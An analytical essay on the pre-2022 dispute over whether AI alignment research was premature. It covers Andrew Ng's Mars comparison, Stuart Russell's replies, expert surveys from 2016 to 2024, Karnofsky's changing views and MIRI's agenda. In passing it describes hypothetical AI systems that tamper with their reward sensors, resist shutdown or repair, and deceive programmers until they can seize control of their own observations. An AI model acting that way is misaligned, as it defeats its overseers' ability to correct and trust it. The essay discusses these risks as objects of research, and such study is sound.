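# The case made before 2022 that alignment research was premature, and how funders answered it

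## The dispute and the people in it

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Between about 2009 and 2021, the people who did it were mainly concerned with future systems far more capable than any that then existed. Throughout that period, people disagreed about whether such work could achieve anything before anyone knew how engineers would build those systems. Many AI researchers and some economists thought it premature. A few philanthropic funders paid for it anyway, above all Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

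Open Philanthropy describes the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI agents act as their developer intends. In a May 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky illustrated why this might be hard with reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour raises it. DeepMind had built such a program to play Atari games, with the game score as its reward, and it learned to play very well. A far better learner acting in the real world could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that the reading always stays at the maximum, then keep people from shutting it down or repairing it. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem the engineers set, but almost certainly not the one they wanted. Karnofsky added that the behaviour might not emerge until a system had become quite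 sophisticated. The research therefore concerned a failure that the AI systems of the time were too weak to produce, and he wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to them.

Several terms for the more capable systems were in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "High-level machine intelligence", a term from a survey of AI researchers, means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such terms direct most of the concern to systems that are human-like or very general. Open Philanthropy wanted a term without that restriction. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effect: it is AI that brings about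 a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition gives three ways to qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology which then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
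- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

An AGI would very likely count as transformative AI, but so might a system that sped up a few sciences enormously and could do little else. This looser definition allows more routes to transformative AI, and Karnofsky wrote that the number of routes was important to his forecast. A sceptic who thought human-like machines were centuries away and a funder who thought transformative AI was possible within decades were therefore sometimes predicting different events.

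### Why anyone studied systems that did not exist

The worry that machines will take control is about as old as the computer, and Alan Turing expected it to happen at some stage. In 2008–09 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" but agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed case for concern in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one of his deliberately simple scenarios, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth into paperclips. Its makers chose the goal badly, and the AI pursues it exactly as given.

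GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a first look at the subject by the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, offers some reasons to start the work decades ahead. A highly capable system may learn and change too quickly for engineers to manage it by trial and error, which is how they make most technology safe. Machine learning at the time had also made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. Finally, it might be important to have a mature safety research effort in place years before advanced AI arrives, and growing one could take a long time. GiveWell's staff considered much of this highly uncertain. They thought that this uncertainty, combined with the plausibility of the risks and the extremely large stakes, favoured preparing.

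### The size of the field in 2015

Very few people were preparing. GiveWell listed five organisations and had budget or revenue figures for two. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had a budget of about $1 million for 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, worked mostly in mathematics and formal logic and took in $1,237,557 in 2014.

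Not all of that money went to AI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counts only explicit work on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines, in the year the organisations spent the money. By that measure, the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at those two institutes, then $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. These figures are rough, because they leave out mainstream computer science that might be relevant and the industry share is based on a guess of $300,000 per researcher. But no plausible correction would make the field large. By comparison, Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and the backers of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory, had committed $1 billion. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical research group in the field, with seven research fellows.

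The first large sum came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who gave $10 million, nearly six times what the field had spent in the previous year. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef 2015) announced the gift in January on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston. The institute used about $6 million of it for an open call for proposals, the first formal one on the subject. *Future of Life Institute grant* (GiveWell 2015) reports that nearly 300 applicants asked for close to $100 million in all. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, and 37 projects received money. Not all of it went to alignment in the narrow sense. Three projects developed ways for an AI system to learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour, while others dealt with AI that explains its decisions to humans, the economic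 effects of AI, and human control over autonomous weapons.

Another grant shows how small the field was in 2015. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), a £1 million grant, shared with Cambridge, would make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest research institute in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

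### The parties

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. He gave the sceptics their best-known line when he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for waiting because he doubted "foom", a scenario in which one small AI project improves so fast that it outmatches the rest of the world. Without foom, he saw less reason to spend heavily in advance.

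Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and led Open Philanthropy for many years until he left in 2024. He had long thought AI safety was important and neglected. In 2016 he wrote that his biggest reservation had been whether anyone could make progress on it, and he still acknowledged that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile".

Two researchers connected with the Future of Humanity Institute examined when the work should be done. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had earlier founded the charitable society Giving What We Can, took a position between the camps. He argued in a 2014 essay that people see distant threats poorly, which he called nearsightedness, so research on a specific danger is often worth more if it comes later, while training people and building a movement are worth more if they come sooner. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, argued in *Allocating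 risk mitigation across time* (2015) that because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, we should, other things equal, prefer earlier work and prioritize risks that might come early.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the most prominent critic from inside the field of delaying alignment research. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells one of his illustrations, in which a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an out-of-office reply.

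### What "too early" does not mean

The too-early argument is that effort on alignment is better spent later, when advanced AI is nearer or its design is known. It differs from two other claims people often made alongside it.

A person who says alignment research is "too early" can grant that the danger is real and the question meaningful, and can even think the danger enormous, as Ord did. Someone who sees no danger, by contrast, thinks the work will never be worth doing. In 2019 Russell collected arguments of this type in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, such as the claims that people can always switch a machine off, or that an AI will have no instinct of self-preservation unless someone builds one in. Someone who finds the subject too speculative to be science objects to its evidence and its concepts. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*,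 held that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension, an objection that would have the same force if AGI were ten years away.

The press often merged the three. In May 2015, Scott Alexander published a blog post on Slate Star Codex, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, discussing several articles that contrasted worried outsiders such as Musk and Stephen Hawking with unworried experts. One, in *Popular Science*, was headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". Alexander noticed that the articles relied on the same few experts, and that some of these experts took a milder view when interviewers let them speak at length. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought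 that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort.

Alexander oversimplified when he concluded that sceptics and believers disagreed about when to start preparing, not about when human-level AI would arrive. He was generalising from a handful of quotations, and Ng, for one, put the danger perhaps centuries away, while the researchers who answered surveys mostly spoke of decades. But he was right that some supposed opponents agreed on a modest amount of early work. The whole field was spending less than $4 million a year, so the practical question in 2015 was whether a few dozen more people should join it.

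Russell, on the other side of the dispute, also blurred the distinction between wanting to wait and thinking the risk negligible. He placed Ng's remark among various "forms of denial", and at the end of his article he described the sceptics as people who argue that the risk is negligible, which does not fit someone who only wants to wait. GiveWell's staff were more careful. They looked specifically for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, as distinct from the claim that the risks might never materialise. They wrote to senior computer scientists, attended a conference on the subject and came away largely unconvinced.

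### Time available, lead time and the premises of the argument

The whole dispute involves comparing two lengths of time. The time available is the number of years until the safety work is needed. The lead time is the number of years the work takes before anyone can use it, including time to train the people who do it.

Suppose a traveller has no passport and her flight leaves in ten weeks, which is her time available. If the passport office has a lead time of eight weeks, she can wait at most two weeks before applying. If she has no idea whether the office needs three weeks or fifteen, she should apply today, even though her flight is no closer. Now suppose the office will replace its application form next month. Filling in the old form would then waste an evening, but her photograph and birth certificate can be used with either form.

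The too-early argument bundles together five premises, and its defenders did not all rely on the same ones:

- Advanced AI is far off.
- Nobody knows its architecture, that is, what its builders will make it from and how it will learn.
- Work done without that knowledge will not carry over to the real system.
- Waiting costs little.
- Money and people have better uses in the meantime.

Even if advanced AI is far off, that is a reason to delay alignment research only if the research will take less time than remains. Russell's example is an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take to develop. Few people would dispute that alignment research can be finished in time if advanced AI is a thousand years away, but that claim needs supporting argument if advanced AI is thirty or fifty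 years away.

The premise that current work will not carry over to later systems would be enough on its own to make technical alignment research premature. If nothing learned today will apply to the eventual system, research today is wasted whether that system arrives in ten years or in two hundred. Not knowing the system's architecture is not enough, because some preparation may suit any design. The strict version of the premise, in which nothing carries over, is hard to believe. If some results carry over and others do not, the question is how much would be lost by waiting, compared with how much the same money and people could do elsewhere. Even the strict version does not settle whether to spend money on training researchers, who can change their methods when the architecture changes.

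The premise that waiting does little harm removes a reason to hurry, but it isn't a reason to wait. The premise that the money has better uses is a reason to withhold it, but on its own this is an ordinary argument about priorities that could count against alignment research at any date. It becomes an argument about timing when the advantage of the other uses is temporary. GiveWell's staff raised a related worry about their own proposal, that others might do the most important work once the risks were more imminent and easier to understand, which would make the early efforts redundant or comparatively inefficient.

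The premises also support each other. Karnofsky had once put significant weight on the argument that AI methods would change too much for present technical work to stay relevant. He came to think this argument was much weaker if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, presumably because methods would have less time to change. A shorter forecast therefore weakens the too-early argument in two ways, because it means there is less time available and today's work is more likely to apply to the system that arrives.

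## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and how many researchers agreed

Andrew Ng compared the issue to Mars on several occasions in 2015 and 2016, and his reasons changed, though people usually quote the comparison as a single argument. Some of his reasons concern timing, while others would count against alignment research at any date.

### The remark in its versions

The fullest version of the comparison comes from a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Asked whether steady progress might produce sentient AI in 40 years, Ng gave no date but said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited machine translation as evidence. Translation programs had by then processed nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they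 translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. He then made the Mars comparison, saying that overpopulation there might be a serious problem "hundreds of years from now", but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

Ng's phrases "hundreds of years" and "not productive" are a few sentences apart. He used the first to forecast the time available and the second to describe what work could achieve at the time. He connected them by saying that evil AI was so far away "that I don't know how to productively work on that". He was arguing that he could not see a useful problem to start on from such a distance, not that distance alone makes the work pointless. His point about algorithms supports that step better than the date does, because if the eventual system were going to use the methods of 2015, a researcher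 could have studied them in 2015 however far off the system was.

Ng repeated the comparison in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a Quora answer that HuffPost republished, and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" This is a premise about the order of events, and it leaves open how long they will take. In the same answer he wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that nobody could predict when one would come. This fits badly with the figure in centuries he gave in the interview. If human-level AI depends on new ideas whose arrival nobody can predict, nobody can be confident that it is centuries away. He may have had more modest breakthroughs in mind, but he offered no other basis for the figure, and in the interview he had qualified it with "I don't know".

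In the Quora answer, Ng also said that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", and that they should worry about lost jobs instead. Calling the danger a phantom implies that it doesn't exist, which is a stronger claim than saying it is too early to work on.

At the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, Ng shifted his position back again. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he compared worrying about killer robots "today" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though he admitted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to justify the worry. He didn't object to other people forming committees to study it, as long as he did not have to sit on one. Hardly anyone at Open Philanthropy would have disagreed with that, since it was a preference about how to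 spend his own time and left room for the few dozen extra researchers the funders wanted to pay.

*Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes another 2015 wording of the remark, which opens by distinguishing intelligence from sentience. Ng believed that engineers were making progress only on intelligence, and that the frightening stories required sentience. But the people he was answering mostly worried about intelligence. Bostrom's paperclip factory needs only a badly chosen goal and great ability to be dangerous, not feelings or malice. Ng's point about sentience therefore answers the fears found in films, and has no bearing on whether alignment research was premature.

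Ng's later statements are closer to the Quora answer than to the conference talk. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. This argument is about motives and regulation, and it does not depend on how far away advanced AI is.

### How well the comparison fits

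Ng's comparison has some merit, because a town planner who set out in 2015 to prevent overcrowding on Mars would have had to guess the settlement's size, building materials, government and food supply. Most of the guesses would have been wrong, and people on Mars could have done the job better later. If alignment research in 2015 resembled this, Ng was right not to work on it.

Ng's comparison fits less well in other respects. Overpopulation is slow and easy to see. A colony of 1,000 people that grows by 2% a year needs about 350 years to reach a million, and anyone who tracks its population can see the trend and respond to it. Karnofsky worried that reward-seeking systems might not show dangerous behaviour until they were already sophisticated. People disagreed about whether AI would give so little warning, and Hanson, for one, expected a more gradual course. But Ng's comparison presupposes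 that AI will develop gradually and that later generations will therefore have time to react.

AI was also attracting far more money than Mars settlement. Google and OpenAI's backers had put large sums into AI, and Ng himself was Baidu's chief scientist. Nobody was spending at anything like that rate on houses for Martian settlers. If many capable people are being paid to make something happen, that is some reason to expect it sooner and certainly a reason to ask what happens if they succeed.

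Readers disagreed at the time about how strong a claim Ng was making with the comparison. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of the interview ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one commenter defended Ng, saying he had only admitted that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which was fair enough in the usual sense of "productive". Another replied that Ng had compared it to a problem that would be absurd to work on, and so had suggested that the worry itself was ridiculous. Both readings seem right, because Ng made the modest claim about his own work and implied the stronger one by choosing Mars as the comparison.

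Only the modest claim, "I don't know how," could be tested against evidence. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals drew far more applicants than it could fund, so many researchers believed there was work they could do. This means the claim was not true of the field in general, though the proposals were not necessarily good.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a better comparison would be a plan to move people to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

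In this version of the story, the move is already in preparation and the danger is there on the first day, so settlers without air would not have several generations to notice a trend. The reply works well against the Quora version, because "we haven't landed yet" is not reassuring if landing unprepared would kill people.

Russell's analogy is a weaker answer to the objection that alignment research was "not productive". Engineers know what people breathe, and they had already built air supplies for submarines and space stations. Nobody in 2019 understood nearly as well how to give a highly capable machine the right goals. Russell replaced Ng's impossible task with one that engineers can clearly do, but the dispute was about which of the two tasks alignment resembled.

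Russell's reply also doesn't address Ng's "hundreds of years". If the first ship leaves in 2300, work on the air supply can be left until later. Planning the trip without considering air sounds reckless because the reader imagines a departure fairly soon, so Russell implicitly assumes less time than Ng does.

Russell had a separate argument for that assumption, which Slate Star Codex quotes from his essay on the website Edge. He reminded people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries that Ernest Rutherford had confidently declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy in a practical way. Less than twenty-four hours later, Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One such case cannot show how often experts go wrong in this direction, and a sceptic could list technologies that have stayed decades away for a very long time. But it does show that a leading expert's confidence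 is weak protection, which may be enough to answer a forecaster who also said "I don't know".

Russell did not assume a very short timeline, however. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the main American association of AI researchers on when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in an article and claimed in its title that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", as he pointed out in a reply written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The poll can't distinguish Russell's view from Ng's, because that answer covers both 26 years and 300, and because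 people who expect the same date may disagree about whether to start preparing.

Yann LeCun came closer to arguing only that it was too early. A commenter in the same forum discussion summarised a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, that he agreed with Elon Musk that important issues would arise when it was, and that for now people should talk about the subject but not act. If this second-hand summary is accurate, LeCun accepted the danger and thought only that it was too soon to act on it, though elsewhere he spoke of designing precautions.

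### What the surveys found

The best evidence of how common the view was comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed researchers in May and June 2016. The team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to answer. Those who replied had somewhat fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a sample of those who did not, but the team judged the differences small.

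AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) began its questions on alignment with Russell's summary of the problem. He says the concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not sentience. The machine's utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, may not match human values, and a capable enough machine will try to preserve itself and gain resources to complete its task. Even a small mismatch can matter. If the machine's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so does not hurt its objective and may help slightly. For example, a delivery system whose objective counts only speed may increase noise, fuel use and danger to pedestrians to go slightly faster.

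The survey then asked whether this argument pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was "to work on this problem today, compared to other problems in AI", and how hard the problem was. The answers on value were:

| Value of working on the problem today | Share of answers, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Much less valuable than other problems | 22% |
| Less valuable | 41% |
| As valuable | 28% |
| More valuable | 7% |
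| Much more valuable | 1.4% |

So 63% of respondents rated the work below other problems in AI, and about 8% rated it above them. But 70% said the problem was at least moderately important, and 39% placed it in one of the top two categories. If the same people answered both questions, between 33% (70 plus 63, minus 100) and 63% of them thought that the problem was real but that work on it was worth less than other work at the time. This group might have agreed that alignment research was premature. About 30% rejected the problem as unreal or unimportant, so their view did not depend on timing.

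"Might" is necessary because the question compares alignment with other problems in AI today, while the too-early argument depends on comparing alignment work today with alignment work in twenty years. A researcher could answer "less valuable" without any view about timing if they thought the problem was hopeless, though important, or that it was moderately important and always would be.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, emphasized that a third of respondents rated the work at least as valuable as other problems in AI, and it saw broad support for both the premises and the conclusions of the safety arguments. That is a generous reading, since most respondents chose one of the bottom two answers. But comparing alignment with other AI problems set a high bar. The field was still tiny in 2016, so a person could rank alignment below the typical problem in AI and still think it deserved several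 times what it was getting.

On a more general question, about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, nearly half of respondents answered more or much more than it did at the time, and only a little over a tenth answered less. But the definition of safety research was broad. It included work on long-term existential risk, making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, formal verification of software, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. Someone who agreed with Ng about Mars could still want more of most of this work.

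Ng's "hundreds of years" was a minority forecast, at least on the survey's most direct question. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than earlier ones had, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asked how many years it would take for this to become feasible, respondents gave median answers of 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. Other respondents considered a few specific occupations first and then the automation of all occupations. Their medians were 50, 90 and 200 years, so a typical respondent in this group left a 10% chance that full automation would take more than two centuries. Because the answers depended so much on the wording, they don't justify much confidence in a forecast of either decades or centuries.

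### The later rounds

Grace and her collaborators repeated the survey three times. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) widened the population to six publication venues in autumn 2023 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In that survey, 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016, and 57% called it harder than other problems, up from 33%.

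Opinion moved less on the value of working on the problem today. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who compared the first three rounds, found that researchers rated the problem as more urgent in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. The growing sense of difficulty may explain part of this, because researchers looking for results will avoid a problem that seems too hard. Difficulty is also a reason to start earlier if one expects a deadline.

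The fourth round collected its answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes it. The team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 of them for the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. Portfolio reports the general question on safety research, which allows a comparison across all four rounds:

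| Year of the answers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years away | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 72% |

Support for safety research rose most when forecasts for advanced AI barely changed, which suggests that long timelines were not the main reason researchers had held back. Support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date moved by one year. In the next survey round, the date came forward by 13 years and support rose by two points. Only 167 people answered the safety question in 2016, but the resulting margin of error of about eight points is too small to account for the 19-point rise. Slate Star Codex, commenting on the 2016 results, had already noted that short forecasts and high estimates of risk were only modestly correlated.

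The broad definition of safety research still limits what we can conclude from this. By 2022 the term covered much work on systems already in use, and some of the new support was probably for that work. Respondents also judged priority relative to the current level, which had risen since 2016, so a steady 70% represents support for a growing total amount of research.

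## The argument from unknown architecture

Ng expected human-level AI to need algorithms that nobody had invented, and he could not see what to work on until somebody invented them. Other doubters made a more general argument, which does not depend on his forecast of centuries:

1. Whether a safety measure works depends on the design of the system.
2. Nobody knows the architecture of AGI.
3. A safety measure that someone develops today will therefore probably not work on AGI.

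The conclusion follows only if alignment research depends strongly on the architecture. A 1960s seat belt would protect the driver of an electric car, because it works regardless of the engine, but a 1960s method of preventing petrol leaks would be useless there. People disagreed about which of the two alignment research resembled.

A simple sum helps to locate the disagreement:

chance that today's work carries over = p × a + (1 − p) × b

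The chance that today's work will be useful is pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the chance that AGI will resemble today's systems in the ways that matter, a is the chance that the work will be useful if it does, and b is the chance that the work will be useful if it does not. If p is 10%, a is 50% and b is 2%, the total is 5% plus 1.8%, or about 7%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts the argument has to believe something like them. MIRI and Scott Alexander thought b was much higher, because some problems would arise in any design. Paul Christiano thought p was high enough to base plans on.

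### Karnofsky's doubts, 2011 to 2016

Karnofsky held a version of the argument for years before he gave it up. In May 2011 he discussed the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and valued the institute's work. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved abnormally, but he admitted that their value was hard to judge so far in advance. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his objection, and that it seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

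Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. The institute distinguished "friendly" AI, whose goals are compatible with human interests, from "unfriendly" AI, and Amodei suspected that these concepts would not apply at all to what happened. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different, and that the actions people associate with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but he said that nobody present knew anything about bombs, that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way, and that people who understood so little could not usefully prepare advice for it.

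Tallinn answered by appealing to the stakes. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who would rather try something at a bad time than do nothing. Stakes that high are a reason to fund work with a small chance of success, but his answer gives no reason to think the chance is more than negligible, which was the point in dispute.

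In the emails that followed, both men guessed at the architecture. Tallinn thought the likeliest route to superintelligence was a program that improved its own code. Karnofsky expected people to write the right algorithm themselves. He found it hard to imagine a program learning general intelligence by trial and error, since it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. Neither described training neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, which is how companies built the large language models of the next decade. Two well-informed people thought hard about the design and missed the method that soon led the field, which is some evidence for the second premise.

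In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Karnofsky described several ways the institute's theory of friendly goals could become useless. Specialised AI might first improve people's ability to prepare for AGI so much that earlier theory had no value. Builders might also never treat intelligence and friendliness as separate properties. As he understood it, programmers judged IBM's quiz-playing program Watson by whether its answers matched those of a well-informed person, and Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was. If builders count a system as intelligent only when it does what they want, then succeeding at making it intelligent may also mean giving it good goals.

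Karnofsky gave most space to a third possibility, that AGI would be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. The institute assumed an "agent", which works out the best action and carries it out. A tool could help researchers study the problem of goals and so make their earlier theory unnecessary. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. His argument did not rest entirely on doubt about architecture, since better tools could make earlier theory unnecessary even if the design of AGI were already known.

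In Open Philanthropy's 2016 document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that the most important factor was what he learned about experts, rather than anything about architecture. He had assumed that experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments, and had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people in machine learning whose colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He then expected the field to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Instead, the book received much praise, Russell agreed with its central worry, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. He concluded that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on these risks, so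 the silence of supposed experts meant little.

Learning more about current methods also changed his view. With reinforcement learning, an agent might be much easier to build than a tool. He had expected a transparent tool, but deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, seemed to produce systems whose reasoning people could not easily inspect. His forecast about architecture had changed within four years, and a sceptic could call this the kind of surprise the argument predicts.

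When Karnofsky backed away from the argument in May 2016, he summed it up as the view that "any technical work done today will have a very low likelihood of being relevant" by the time transformative AI arrived. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, and partly because conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that much of the work was worth doing regardless of when that happened.

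That spring his team also asked 35 AI researchers to talk, deliberately looking for sceptics, and had 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined. Most of the participants had not thought about the subject for long, so their general support is weak evidence that the work would apply to future architectures.

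### Hanson and the nuclear plant

Hanson made the engineering case for waiting in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He described how engineers check the design of a large nuclear plant. They list everything that could go wrong, and every pair of failures, ask what each would lead to, and change the design to prevent the worst cases. In his account, engineers can study problems they have not yet seen, and most of the failures they imagine never happen. But they need a particular plan to work from, in which this strut can break and that pipe can burst.

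A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could fail together, and engineers with a plan can at least start checking them. They couldn't do this from a description such as "a building that makes electricity from nuclear reactions", which doesn't list any parts.

Hanson had been an AI researcher, and he had noticed that papers often showed a system's architecture as a diagram of boxes. He suspected that the architecture mattered less than the researchers claimed, and that good systems worked well because people had put a lot of work into the whole system. He wanted experiments to measure whether a better architecture improved performance by 10% or by a factor of 100. If he was right about performance, many failures probably also come from the many small decisions made during that work. In that case, someone who correctly guessed in 2015 that AGI would be a neural network would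 still know very little about how it might fail.

He expected this engineering to make up almost all the eventual work, and distinguished it from general thinking about what sorts of problems and architectures might appear. He thought the general thinking could start early, but that 100 people were probably enough for it, and even ten might be. His point about concrete designs was therefore an objection to expecting a finished safety measure from MIRI, not to having a group that small. His other reasons for waiting concerned information and money.

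Nuclear power also offers an example for the other side. In any reactor, each generation of neutrons is larger or smaller than the last by some factor. If that factor stays at 1.01 for a thousand generations, the reaction becomes about 21,000 times as strong. A physicist who knows this cannot predict which pipe will burst, but knows that every design will have to control that factor. MIRI's researchers hoped to find facts of this kind about AI.

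### Problems that any design would share

MIRI published its plan for such research in December 2014, and *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented it together with six supporting papers. MIRI agreed that the architecture was unknown and gave this as its reason for developing basic concepts and theory. It wrote on its web page for the agenda that "little is known about the design or implementation details" of such systems.

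Soares and Fallenstein also conceded a great deal to Hanson's side. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it was "difficult if not impossible to begin most of that work in advance". They looked for problems that researchers could start on anyway, and set four conditions. First, a problem had to allow progress at once. Second, few other people should be working on it, and ordinary AI research should be unlikely to solve it. Third, solving it had to help with alignment in particular, as opposed to making AI more capable. Fourth, people could not safely hand it over to a future AI.

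Soares and Fallenstein defended early theory with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a supposed chess-playing machine, argued that no mechanism could really play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program traces a tree of every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then works backwards from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers need the idea to understand what their practical shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

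One of their examples starts from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007. It scores any agent π by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one of them, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count most. The formula does not depend on what the agent is made of. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out a flaw in it. The agent learns of its reward only through what it observes, so an agent with a very high score is likely to seize control of its own observations. If the programmers punish it for trying, they give it a reason to deceive them until it can succeed. This problem, usually called reward tampering, is the same as in Karnofsky's example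 of a machine that alters its reward sensor, and here it appears before anyone has chosen an architecture.

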